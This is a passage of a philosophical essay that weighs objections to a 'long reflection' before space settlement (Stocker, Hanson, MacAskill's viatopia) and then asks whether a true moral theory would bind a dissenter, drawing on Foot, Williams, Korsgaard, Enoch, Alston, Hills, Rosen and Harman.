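If humanity gets through all this and begins to reflect, Stocker thinks somebody would soon break the agreement, because the first group to settle the galaxy could gain more than it would by waiting. He compares this to the Allies' decision to build an atomic bomb before the Axis powers could. (German scientists turned out not to be close to having one, so fear of a rival can be enough to prompt such a decision.) Stocker adds that if everyone knew it was selfishly rational to leave, they would also know that the reflection had no chance of being completed, and waiting would be pointless.

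This conclusion holds only under some assumptions about what people want. Suppose that each of several powers values a completed reflection at 10, leaving first at 8, and being left behind at 1. A power that is sure the others will wait does best to wait too. If it gives probability *p* to all of them waiting, then waiting is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which is more than 8 only if *p* is above about 78 percent. With ten rivals who are each 99 percent likely to wait, *p* is about 90 percent and the agreement can hold. With a hundred such rivals, *p* is about 37 percent and each power does better to leave.

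If leaving first were worth 12, each power would do best to leave no matter what the others did, and Stocker would be right. The agreement has a better chance if few groups can leave, each can see what the others are doing, and winning a race would not gain them much more than agreeing would.

The race might also begin within the solar system. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter describes a podcast episode of November 2026 in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. They also discuss the advantages of being the first to build industry in the solar system, such as claiming scarce orbital slots and using materials found in space instead of launching them from Earth. A country with a monopoly on launches could enforce a pause on interstellar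 settlement by refusing to launch anyone's ships. But its rivals would have to trust it not to send its own, and if they expected the monopoly, they would have a reason to race now.

People would also have to keep the agreement for a very long time. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and Stocker asks why people would sacrifice their own interests for descendants further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen. After the failed revolutions of 1848, Herzen asked his comrades whether they really wanted to turn the living into galley slaves, hauling a barge for future generations. People might be more willing to wait if they lived long enough to see the end of the reflection, but whether to extend life that far is another question they were supposed to leave open.

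People can live with little change. An Egyptian farmer in 2000 BC lived much as his great-grandfather had, and many people today dislike change and vote against it. But the farmer's life stayed the same because nobody knew how to improve it. People in a long reflection would know that they could have something different and that others were stopping them.

Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce a long reflection. If so, the ordering objection also applies to enforcement, because humanity would have to choose its government before it had reflected on how it wanted to be governed.

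### Hanson's criticism

Hanson, an economist, thinks that even this understates how much control a long reflection would need. Stocker worries about dramatic events such as a launch to another star, but most irreversible change comes from large numbers of small choices that reinforce each other. After 1900, for example, the world's cities were rebuilt around the car without anyone having decided on it. People bought cars one at a time, shops and houses moved to suit them, and within a few decades it would have been enormously expensive to go back. Hanson argues that preventing all change of this kind for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and that such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

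He also thinks that the reflection might never end. After centuries in an unchanging world devoted to discussing values, people would come to see that world as normal, and many would think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, such as the agreement of 95 percent of people, then 6 percent could keep everyone else in it forever.

Some defenders of the long reflection answer that they want to prevent only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. People could go on buying cars, since a later generation could rebuild the cities if it cared enough, but they could not send out ships that no one could ever catch. Hanson responds that reversibility is a matter of cost and coordination, and that with enough spending and coordination, perhaps anything except extinction could be reversed. This seems to overlook physical limits. Nobody could catch a ship moving away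 at nearly the speed of light, whereas rebuilding every city would be possible but ruinously expensive. Still, some important changes lie between these cases. If people gradually replaced their brains with computers, a later generation might have the technology to change back, but by then nobody might want to use it.

Others reply that Hanson dislikes the long reflection mainly because he values different things. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work and mostly earn just enough to keep running. Many readers find this horrible. These critics say that Hanson seems willing to accept such a future, so he naturally sees little point in a long delay to avoid it. Hanson answers that this future contains a great deal of what he values, probably more than our world does. He would prefer it to a reflection that never ended.

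The difference in values explains why Hanson and his critics disagree about how bad the alternatives are. One critic agrees that an everlasting reflection is a real danger, but thinks it would be better than extinction or a future ruled by ruthless competition. But Hanson's argument about small choices does not depend on his liking the future in his book. Someone who hated that future could still think that nobody can stop the world from changing for ten thousand years without controlling almost everything people do.

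### Philosophy in quiet surroundings

The long reflection would be a waste if people living through it thought badly. Its supporters seem to assume that philosophers are led astray by the pressures of their own time, so that Aristotle would have written a better *Politics* if he had not lived among slave owners. Stocker thinks that those pressures may also be responsible for what is good in philosophy. His example is the historian Thucydides, who wanted his book to last for all time but could not have written it unless he had lived through a particular war. (He was a general in that war, and the Athenians exiled him after he failed to save a city.)

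Stocker also doubts that people in a long reflection would be free from such pressures. Aristotle defended slavery, which his society relied on. Similarly, if humanity had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious computer programs, philosophers who owed their safety to this might be slow to notice that it was wrong.

One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* makes a related objection. Any step in an argument might be mistaken, so the longer people reason without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to go wrong. If each step is 99 percent reliable, a 200-step argument has only a 13 percent chance of having no mistakes. The reader thinks people have to try things out in ethics, as in anything else.

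People in a long reflection would still fall ill, bring up children and quarrel over money, and these experiences could test many of their moral ideas. Ideas about how to govern a thousand planets would be harder to test. Small communities could perhaps try out different ways of living within the solar system, as Mill thought people should do in any free society. But if the reflection ruled out most large experiments, people would have to answer some of the biggest questions through reasoning alone.

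### Who decides, and what they may do meanwhile

Somebody would have to write the rules of the reflection. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) complains that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to act as humanity's legislators, although nobody gave it to them. MacAskill himself strongly favours spreading power widely, as Wiblin reports in the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). MacAskill thinks that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view, even after reflection. People like Stalin and Hitler are also more likely than most to become dictators. Nobody contradicts dictators once they are in power, so they have less reason to reflect.

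MacAskill acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate power than spread it. If any of a hundred groups could destroy the world, they would prefer to have one powerful group in charge until the danger has passed. This is another form of the ordering objection, because people may need to concentrate power to become safe and then spread it again to think well, and those who hold the power may not want to give it up.

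He compares the task to that of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions and left most of the decisions for later. The comparison is less reassuring than he may intend, because the convention's procedure was not neutral between outcomes and slaves had no say in it. The delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any constitutional amendment that would allow an earlier ban. They also gave every state the same number of senators and said that no state could lose its equal share without its consent, so Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

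The rules would also have to protect people who disagreed with them. A woman who thinks humanity has reflected enough should be free to argue for this, but most people would agree that she should not be free to launch a starship. It is less clear whether she should be free to design one. The authorities would be tempted to treat her research as a threat, and she might then conclude that she could not rely on open debate. The inquiry could also uncover dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a worse weapon, which would give the authorities another reason to restrict what people may study.

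Some activities would be easier to postpone than others. Interstellar travel is expensive and offers little to the people who pay for it in their own lifetimes. A treatment that stopped ageing would also change society permanently, but almost everyone would want it for themselves and their parents. A government that funded Alzheimer's research but banned treatments that let people live past 120 would soon lose power. The reflection therefore seems more feasible if people forbid only a few large, visible projects and accept that much else will change.

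### When to stop

Nobody could know in advance how long the questions would take to answer. Stocker wonders why people enjoying a 10,000-year philosophical project would want to finish it.

The simplest rule for ending the reflection would be to set a date, but the date might come when people were about to make an important discovery, or centuries after they had run out of new arguments. A more flexible rule would be to continue for as long as new arguments were still changing people's minds. But people might stop changing their minds because they were bored or afraid to disagree. Their views might also keep changing forever, as fashions in clothes do, without anyone learning anything.

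The participants could also agree at the start on what to do if they never reached agreement, such as voting or dividing the universe equally. When MacAskill considered an equal division in 2018, he supposed that each of ten billion people might get a thousand galaxies, though on Ord's count of the galaxies still within reach, each would get about two. Such a fallback would reassure people who feared that the discussion would never end, but it would also affect the discussion. Someone who was satisfied with an equal share would have little to gain from being persuaded, and a group that expected to win the vote could wait for it.

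### Leaving the judgement to people

Many people now expect AI to do much of the work of a long reflection. Under MacAskill's plan, AI systems would supply arguments and people would judge them. The systems might also create new kinds of experience for people to learn from, and people might gradually hand over more of the decisions. In the extracts in MichaelA, he called it reckless to hand over the whole question at once because that would not keep humanity's options open. If people told an obedient system to find out what was right and then do it, and it got the answer wrong, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

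This division of labour may be hard to maintain. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, often because they have no strong views and are happy to take advice. A handful of people in a few companies currently decide what sort of advice the systems give. He would like AI to encourage people to think about their values and other people, without promoting a particular moral view. But an adviser that chooses which arguments to present, and in what order, can influence a person's verdict even if that person formally makes the judgement.

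People may also not be the best judges. *The Long (Self-)Correction* says that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. If that is right, people may reject good arguments from a machine and accept bad ones. Handing the judgement to a machine would not solve the problem, because people would still have to judge which machine to trust.

### Shorter and looser versions

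If machines can think very fast, the reflection might not need to be long. Stocker considers this the best reply to his own objections. He cites an estimate that everyone who has ever lived has performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental operations in total, while a computer the size of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second. If moral questions need only computation, such a machine might answer them in days. Not even one generation would have to sacrifice a lifetime, let alone 500. There would be little time for anyone to break the agreement, and none for Hanson's unchanging society to develop.

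Stocker says the ordering objection remains, because people would have to build the machine first and could make a disastrous choice while building it. He also says the result would no longer be the long reflection that Ord made central to his account of history, though he thinks Ord would probably be pleased. This second complaint matters only to someone who cares about the length for its own sake.

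A more serious difficulty is that a short reflection conflicts with MacAskill's wish to leave the judgement to people. A machine might produce a thousand years' worth of arguments in an afternoon, but someone reading a book a day would finish only about 1,800 in five years. People would have to either trust the machine's summaries or take as long as they need to read the arguments, which would make the reflection long again. *For A Deep Reflection* expects AI to become a better decision-maker than any human, which suggests trusting the machine. A reader replies that the AI systems people are now building lack genuine creativity, so the work would go at human speed.

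The same reader thinks that people should reflect while they expand into space, not before. In the passage that Aldred quotes, Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests that reflection might continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. This avoids nearly all of the problems with stability, because nobody has to wait. It also lets people learn from what they try. But it gives up much of what the long reflection was for. A colony a thousand light years away would hear about a moral discovery a thousand years late, and colonists who kept slaves could ignore it. People might reduce this danger by expanding slowly, or by agreeing on a few rules before anyone left, which would bring back some of the wait.

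MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. Governments might, for example, ban the settlement of other stars for thirty years, after which the ban would lapse unless they renewed it. A minority could not then prolong the wait by refusing to end it, which deals with Hanson's worry about a permanent veto. Hanson accepts that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. There is some precedent for a partial pause. In 1959 twelve countries agreed to set aside their disputes over who owns Antarctica, without requiring anyone to give up a claim, and the treaty has held for more than sixty years. But few people stood to make money from Antarctica, and every government would have a reason to prepare to launch ships as the end of a ban on settling other stars approached.

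MacAskill now prefers a more general aim. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. He compares viatopia to high ground, which lost travellers should head for even if they don't yet know their destination. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with what the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopians have usually been wrong about what was ideal. Protopians may have no way to set priorities when many problems arrive at once, for instance when deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can become wiser first.

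His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debates that better arguments tend to win. None of this requires people to stop inventing things or changing how they live, so viatopia avoids the complaint about galley slaves. It also seems less vulnerable to the ordering objection than Ord's three stages, because people can approach it gradually and do some of their reflecting on the way.

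A commenter on the forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, asks when viatopians and protopians would act differently, since both want people to be rich, healthy and safe. The commenter suggests that competitive markets, with taxes on activities that harm others, might already be the best route to viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Another commenter answers that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could be true even if one person is rich and eight billion are miserable. The first agrees that governments would also have to redistribute wealth, though the two could both support viatopia and still disagree about how much to redistribute.

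The list also includes keeping many futures possible and making the new institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. If one group can end everyone else's options by launching a ship, somebody has to be able to stop it, which again raises Stocker's question of who that would be and how they got the power. Hanson's worry also applies, since institutions that are hard for a tyrant to overturn may be equally hard to change for people who decide, after careful thought, that they were a mistake. MacAskill has promised further essays on what viatopia would look like in practice, and how well it answers these objections will depend on how he proposes to keep its institutions stable while still allowing people to change them.

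## Whether a true theory would bind everyone and oblige them to believe it

Suppose humanity overcomes these difficulties and finishes reflecting after ten thousand years, and nearly everyone who took part accepts total utilitarianism. Suppose too that the theory is true and requires everyone to give a tenth of their income to a fund that will create happy people around other stars. Nora has followed all the arguments for it. She can explain them better than most of the people they convinced, and she has looked for a mistake without finding one. But she cannot believe that it is wrong not to create a happy person, since if nobody creates him, nobody has lost anything.

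People who accept the theory may say that it binds Nora as much as anyone else. They could mean any of four things:

- The theory's requirements apply to her, so she acts wrongly if she keeps the money.
- She has a reason to pay.
- She ought to believe the theory.
- She is to blame if she does not pay, or does not believe it.

A ban on feeding pigeons applies to a tourist who has never heard of it. If the ban is silly, she may have no reason to obey it apart from the fine. Nobody thinks she ought to believe that it is a good law, and few people would blame her for breaking it. Moral requirements may be different, but it takes an argument to get from any one of these claims to another: that a requirement applies to someone, that she has a reason to obey it, that she ought to believe it is correct, and that she is to blame if she breaks it.

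### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of their desires. Hypothetical requirements apply only to people with certain desires or interests, as the philosopher Philippa Foot explains in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971). For example, a traveller should catch a certain train if she wants to get home, but this advice no longer applies if she would rather stay where she is. The moral requirement not to torture people still applies to someone who enjoys torture.

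Foot thought this difference mattered much less than Kant supposed. Hauptli's *Foot's “Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives”* (2013), a set of teaching notes, reproduces the main passages of her 1972 paper. One of her examples is the rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who thinks it is nonsense, but he may have no reason to follow it. A requirement can therefore apply to someone without giving him a reason to comply, and Foot could find nothing in moral requirements that made them different in this respect. She suggested that they feel inescapable because adults teach them so strictly. People can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving, and they may similarly feel that they have to do what morality demands although there is no special sense in which they have to.

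On this view, the theory may well apply to Nora, but whether she has a reason to pay depends on what she cares about. Foot accepted that an amoral man, who cares about nothing that morality requires, could correctly deny that he had any reason to be moral. She did not think this should worry people who do care, whom she compared to an army of volunteers. She wrote that the citizens of Leningrad were not troubled during the siege by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans, even though they might not have felt that devotion.

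The comparison with etiquette seems unfair because torture hurts somebody very badly, while ignoring the rule about invitations hurts nobody. Foot could agree, and say that this is why most people care much more about the rule against torture. But many people think the victim's pain gives the torturer a reason to stop even if he does not care about it. Foot later gave up her view. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she wrote that she had gone wrong by holding "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action", on which every reason has to rest on a desire.

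Nora is also unlike the amoral man. She volunteered for the army long ago, and disagrees with the others about where it should march.

### Williams on what a person could come to care about

For Kant, knowing that an act is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued against this in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberating soundly from the motives she already has could motivate her to do it. These motives need not be selfish and include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires.

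On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to drink it, even if he thinks he does, because his wish to drink it depends on the mistake. People can also have reasons they don't know about. Deliberation can change what people want, as when someone vividly imagines getting her wish and finds that she no longer wants it.

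Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation would change this. Williams argues that the family's claim cannot be true:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
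2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does on purpose.
3. So Owen would have to acquire a new motive, and he would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly, not because a moving speech had swept him along.
4. But he can deliberate only from the motives he has. If those led him to enlist, his reason would have depended on his motives after all.

Williams allowed that people can criticise someone like Owen in many ways, such as by calling him selfish or cruel, or by saying that things would go better if he were different. But Williams called it "bluff" to add that he is irrational when nothing he cares about supports what they want him to do.

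Whether Nora has a reason to pay then depends on her motives. If she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, she has a reason to pay without knowing it. The theory is true, so paying would satisfy her wish, and her mistake about the theory is like the mistake about the gin. If she cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and would still do so however well she deliberated, she has no such reason. It could be very hard to tell which description fits her. Williams said there is no sharp boundary between rational deliberation and a change of heart, so her friends could always hope that one more conversation would persuade her.

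The most common objection to Williams is that some reasons seem not to depend on motives. He accepted that if a man had no interest in his health, and neither new information nor deliberation would give him one, he would have no reason to take medicine he needed. Parfit thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, so he found this incredible in a case where the medicine would prevent years of agony. Williams would ask what "reason" means here, beyond that it would be better for the man to take the medicine. Parfit eventually decided that they had been using different concepts, which would explain why neither convinced the other.

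### Korsgaard's argument from agency

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to show, without appealing to moral facts of Parfit's kind, that everyone has a reason to be moral. If there is something that every person must value in order to act at all, then moral reasons can meet Williams's requirement, because they will connect with motives that everyone has. She developed this idea in her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*.

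She starts from people's ability to step back from their own desires. A dog that wants to chase a cat chases it, but a person who feels an urge to hit someone can notice the urge and ask whether to act on it. On her account, the person then needs a reason, and needs a principle to decide which desires count as reasons. If somebody else imposed the principle, the person would still have to ask whether to follow it. So people have to give themselves the principle and be, in St Paul's phrase, a law to themselves.

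Korsgaard admits that this does not yet lead to morality. A person could adopt the principle of doing whatever she feels like at the moment, or whatever is best for herself over her whole life. Her choice depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A person may think of herself as a mother, a Catholic or somebody's friend, and each of these descriptions gives her reasons to act. A psychiatrist, for example, has a reason not to reveal her patients' secrets. Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" means she would no longer be the person she values being. If obligations came only from identities like these, they would differ between people and between societies.

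To get beyond this, Korsgaard asks why people need practical identities. Her answer is that they are human, and human beings cannot act without reasons. Suppose a woman treats being a mother as a source of reasons. She can ask whether it really matters that creatures like her live up to their identities. If she says no, she has no reason to do anything. If she says yes, she is treating her own humanity as important, not only her motherhood. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts has to value their own humanity.

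This does not show that she has to value anybody else's humanity. Korsgaard agrees with critics of similar arguments that consistency alone does not require it, since a woman could consistently think that her humanity matters to her and a stranger's matters only to him. She answers that reasons are not private. Wittgenstein argued that there could be no language that only one person could ever understand, because nothing would then count as using a word wrongly. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. If a man torments a stranger, and the stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him, he cannot hear the question as mere noise. He realises that in the stranger's place he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop, and that he would think so because he is a person, as the stranger is.

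Critics have found this step the hardest to accept. Korsgaard may have shown that reasons must be of a kind that people can share and discuss, but the claim that each person has to act on everyone's reasons is much stronger. Two chess players, for example, can understand each other's reasons perfectly, but when Black sees that White has a reason to take her queen, she does not acquire a reason to help.

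### Agents and shmagents

Enoch objects to the whole strategy, even if every step works. Silverstein (2015) explains the objection in *The Shmagency Question* with another point about chess. Playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent, so a move that leads to checkmate is the correct move in chess. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave, whatever the correct move is. The aim of the game gives her reasons only if she has a reason to play.

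Enoch thinks the same is true of being an agent. Suppose Korsgaard proves that nobody counts as an agent unless she values humanity. A sceptic could reply that he is happy to be a shmagent, who is very like an agent but does not value humanity. To answer him, Korsgaard would have to show that he has a reason to be an agent. She could not take that reason from the nature of agency, because the sceptic is asking why he should care about agency.

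Silverstein rejects a reply that Korsgaard's defenders often give, that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents. He points out that people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep, and that they can choose to stop by taking a sleeping pill. Taking the pill is itself an action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as a man isn't trapped in his office because he has to do something there in order to leave. Even if agency were inescapable, this would not help Korsgaard much, because being unable to stop doing something doesn't give a person a reason to do it, as with a man falling off a cliff.

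Silverstein thinks there is a better reply. If the sceptic is an agent wondering whether to remain one, his question is like asking whether to have a general anaesthetic, or whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his friends, and he can answer it with the ordinary reasons that agents have. If he is not an agent, it is not clear that he can be asking for reasons, since only agents look for reasons to act. Silverstein concludes that no question about reasons remains unanswered. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, just as a man who had no reason to become a father may still have a reason to feed his daughter.

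These replies weaken Enoch's objection if valuing humanity really is part of being an agent, but they also make that claim harder to believe. A torturer deliberates, plans and chooses his tools, and most people would say that he is acting. If "agent" means someone who values humanity, Korsgaard still has to show that the torturer is an agent. If it means someone who does things for reasons, she has to show that he secretly values the person he is torturing.

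In any case, Nora does value humanity. She looks after her neighbours and would give far more than a tenth of her income to save people's lives. She denies only that valuing people means making more of them. Korsgaard says that she is explaining where obligation comes from, not which obligations people have, so her argument could succeed and still not give Nora a reason to pay. Her argument also makes the authority of morality depend on each person's own mind. Korsgaard could say that Nora has overlooked one of her own commitments, but she would have to show this from what Nora values, not just from what everyone else has concluded.

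A realist like Parfit or Enoch can say more simply that Nora has a reason to pay, whether or not she cares, because paying would do a great deal of good. If that is right, anyone to whom the theory applies has a reason to comply with it, but this does not make the theory any easier for Nora to believe.

### Control over belief

In 1988 the philosopher William Alston asked his readers to try to believe that the United States was still a British colony. He thought they could not do it even if they were offered half a billion dollars. If people are obliged to do only what they can do, and they cannot choose what to believe, it seems to follow that nobody is ever obliged to believe anything.

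The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) sets out the kinds of control that Alston distinguished. People can picture a pink elephant just by deciding to, turn on a light at once by pressing a switch, and learn the piano by practising for years. They can also influence some things without being able to control them. Alston thought that people have hardly any control over their beliefs beyond this kind of influence. Someone who does not know the first word on page 3 of a book can open it and find out, but she can't decide in advance what she will find. Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to believe in God to go to mass and take holy water, but many people who tried it would remain unbelievers.

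Williams thought believing at will was impossible for a deeper reason. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a woman knew she had adopted a belief simply because she chose to, she would know she would have adopted it whether or not it was true, and she could hardly go on thinking of it as a belief. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary people, the Credamites, who can make themselves believe things at will but immediately forget that they have done so. Even if the Credamites are possible, their example doesn't help Nora much, because she would remember choosing her belief.

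Some philosophers accept that people cannot choose their beliefs but think they still have duties about what to believe. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), points out that Alston's reasoning seems to prove too much. If people can have duties only about what they control, it is natural to say the same about reasons, and then nobody could have a reason to believe anything. But a woman who sees dark clouds plainly has a reason to believe that it will rain. *Epistemic Deontologism and Role-Oughts* defends duties of belief using an idea from the philosopher Richard Feldman. Teachers ought to explain things clearly because that is part of being a teacher, even if they are hopeless at it. In the same way, Feldman thought, believers ought to follow the evidence even if they cannot choose to.

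People also control much of what they do before they form a belief. They can look for more evidence, listen to those who disagree with them, and learn to distrust gossip. In an 1877 essay, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. The shipowner sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but Clifford thought he was guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford held that everyone is always obliged to have sufficient evidence for every belief, while William James was more permissive.

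Nora has done everything Clifford could ask. If she ought to believe the theory, it must be in Feldman's sense, because the evidence supports the theory and she has failed to respond to it. The theory's truth is not enough to show this. In the third century BC, Aristarchus said that the earth goes round the sun. He was right, but other astronomers were not obliged to agree, because they could reasonably point out that the stars did not seem to shift as expected if the earth moved. After ten thousand years of argument, the evidence for total utilitarianism might be much better than Aristarchus's, and Nora might be reasoning badly. Or it might be evidence that careful people can weigh in different ways. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always exactly one right response to a body of evidence, and in ethics, where much of the evidence is people's intuitions, it would be surprising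 if there were.

Nora has far more control over what she does. She can adopt the theory as a policy, acting as if it were true without believing it. Jurors do something similar when they think a man is guilty but acquit him because the prosecution has not proved it. Nora might adopt the policy because she is morally uncertain. If she thinks the theory has a one in five chance of being true, and that she will only have wasted some money if it is false, paying may be a sensible precaution. She would have more reason to refuse if the theory required her to let her neighbour's child starve to pay for the new people, since on her own view that would be a terrible wrong.

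The people around other stars need Nora's money, and it buys the same things whether she believes the theory or only follows it as a policy. But someone who follows a moral theory only as a policy may not know how to apply it to new cases, and may be quick to drop it when following it requires a large sacrifice.

### Trusting those who reflected longer

Nora could come to believe the theory without finding the arguments any more convincing. She might reason that billions of careful people have thought about the question for longer than she has and are probably right. This would be moral deference, which means holding a moral belief because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it.

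Many people find moral deference odd. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone who is wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. She can properly take a friend's word on whether animals feel pain, but it seems much stranger for her to take a friend's word that eating meat is wrong and inquire no further. Hills thinks this is because morality calls for understanding as well as true belief. A person who understands why something is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to say about a slightly different case. This ability is hard to acquire just by listening to someone who has it.

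Hills argues that moral understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and enables them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who does it to protect his reputation. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the correct change because someone told him to. He may mean well, but he is not responding to whatever makes the action right, so she thinks it lacks moral worth. If Nora pays her tenth because most people think she should, she is in the same position as the third shopkeeper.

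Hills thinks that people should sometimes defer. She compares moral advice to advice about drink. A temperate person stops after one glass, but someone who knows that he can't stop had better not start. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow someone else's. She discusses Karen Jones's case of Peter, who hates sexism but is bad at recognising it. When the women he knows say that a man is sexist, Peter should believe them even if he cannot see why.

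A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), accepts that understanding is better than mere knowledge, but denies that people gain understanding by ignoring reliable advice. This seems right about Nora, who has already tried to understand why the theory is true. If she disregards the majority, she will have neither understanding nor a true belief. Deferring to them would at least give her the true belief, and she could keep trying to understand why it is true.

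Enoch makes a stronger case in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines a man whose country often goes to war. The man has supported several of these wars and later decided he was wrong, while his friend opposed them from the start. Another war is about to begin, and the man is inclined to support it but his friend is against it. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend. If he insists on judging for himself so that he can exercise his own moral understanding, he makes it more likely that he will help to kill people unjustly. We would think badly of a doctor who refused to consult a more experienced colleague because she wanted to work out the diagnosis herself.

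Patients defer to doctors all the time. The philosopher Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommended it has done the right thing for a good reason, even though she has no idea how it works, and that acting on moral advice can be just as worthy. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that this difference matters in the moral case. People who take medicine mostly want to get well, and it makes little difference how they came to choose the right pill. But most parents would be sorry to learn that their son was kind to his sister only because a trusted adviser had told him that kindness was right.

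Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong with moral deference but rejects all the main explanations of what it is, including the one based on understanding. Paulina Sliwa, whose view Hills also discusses, thinks there may be nothing to explain. Many of the examples that make deference seem odd involve someone who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. It would be alarming if someone did not know this, but such a person should certainly take advice. Nora's question about whether to create happy people is much harder, so it would not be alarming if she asked for help.

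Doctors, however, have a record that people can check by seeing whether their patients recover. Enoch's friend has a record too, since the man himself came to agree with him about the earlier wars. It is less clear what record the majority has in Nora's case. Before considering what others think, she gives the theory a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose people had an 80 percent chance of agreeing on the theory if it was true, and a 10 percent chance if it was false. Their agreement should then raise her confidence to about 67 percent. But if they had a 60 percent chance of agreeing on it even if it was false, because they all went to the same schools or wanted to get along, her confidence should rise only to 25 percent. If billions of people learned the theory from the same few teachers, their agreement is not much better evidence than the teachers' own.

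Nora could look for better evidence in her own past. If she has resisted the majority on ten other moral questions and later come to see for herself that they were right about nine, she has the same kind of evidence as the man with the friend, and it would be stubborn to ignore it. If she has never come round to their view about anything, she has much less reason to trust them, although she might also wonder whether her own judgment is at fault.

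Enoch's argument from risk to others is also harder to apply to Nora than to the man. If he is wrong about the war, he will have helped to kill people, whereas if she is wrong, some people who could have existed never will. She and the majority disagree about whether that wrongs anyone, or is bad at all.

### Rosen, Zimmerman and Harman on blame

Suppose Nora neither defers nor pays. If the theory is true and applies to her, she acts wrongly. But most philosophers think people can act wrongly without being to blame, as the Harvard handout notes in criticising Alston.

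Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have each argued that moral ignorance often excuses people. They begin with ignorance of ordinary facts. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is not to blame if the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. If she did not bother to read the label, she is to blame for not reading it, and so for what followed. Rosen and Zimmerman think that the same reasoning applies to someone who does not know that what she is doing is wrong:

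1. She is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for not knowing that it was wrong.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance came from something else for which she is to blame, such as refusing to listen to criticism.
3. If she did not know that refusing to listen was wrong, the same question arises about that.
4. So if she is to blame for anything, she must at some point have done something that she believed at the time to be wrong.

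Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be sure anyone is to blame, because we can hardly ever find such a point. His best-known example is a Hittite lord who bought and sold slaves more than three thousand years ago. Everyone he had ever met took slavery for granted, and only a moral genius in his position would have seen that it was wrong. What he did was terrible, but Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him for it.

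Nora has a better excuse than the Hittite, who never asked whether slavery was wrong, because she has done little but ask such questions. Her ignorance does not result from anything she did while thinking it wrong, so on Rosen and Zimmerman's view she is plainly not to blame.

But this view excuses many people whom it seems natural to blame. On this view, a fanatic who has never doubted that he should murder his neighbours may be blameless, while a man who hesitated before joining in is guilty. Elizabeth Harman rejects the argument for this kind of reason in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its profits. Harman thinks Max is to blame for both the killings and his belief, because he does not care enough about the people he kills, and believing that he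 ought to kill them is part of that failure. She can still excuse the nurse with the mislabelled bottle, who cares about her patient as much as she should and is mistaken only about what the bottle contains.

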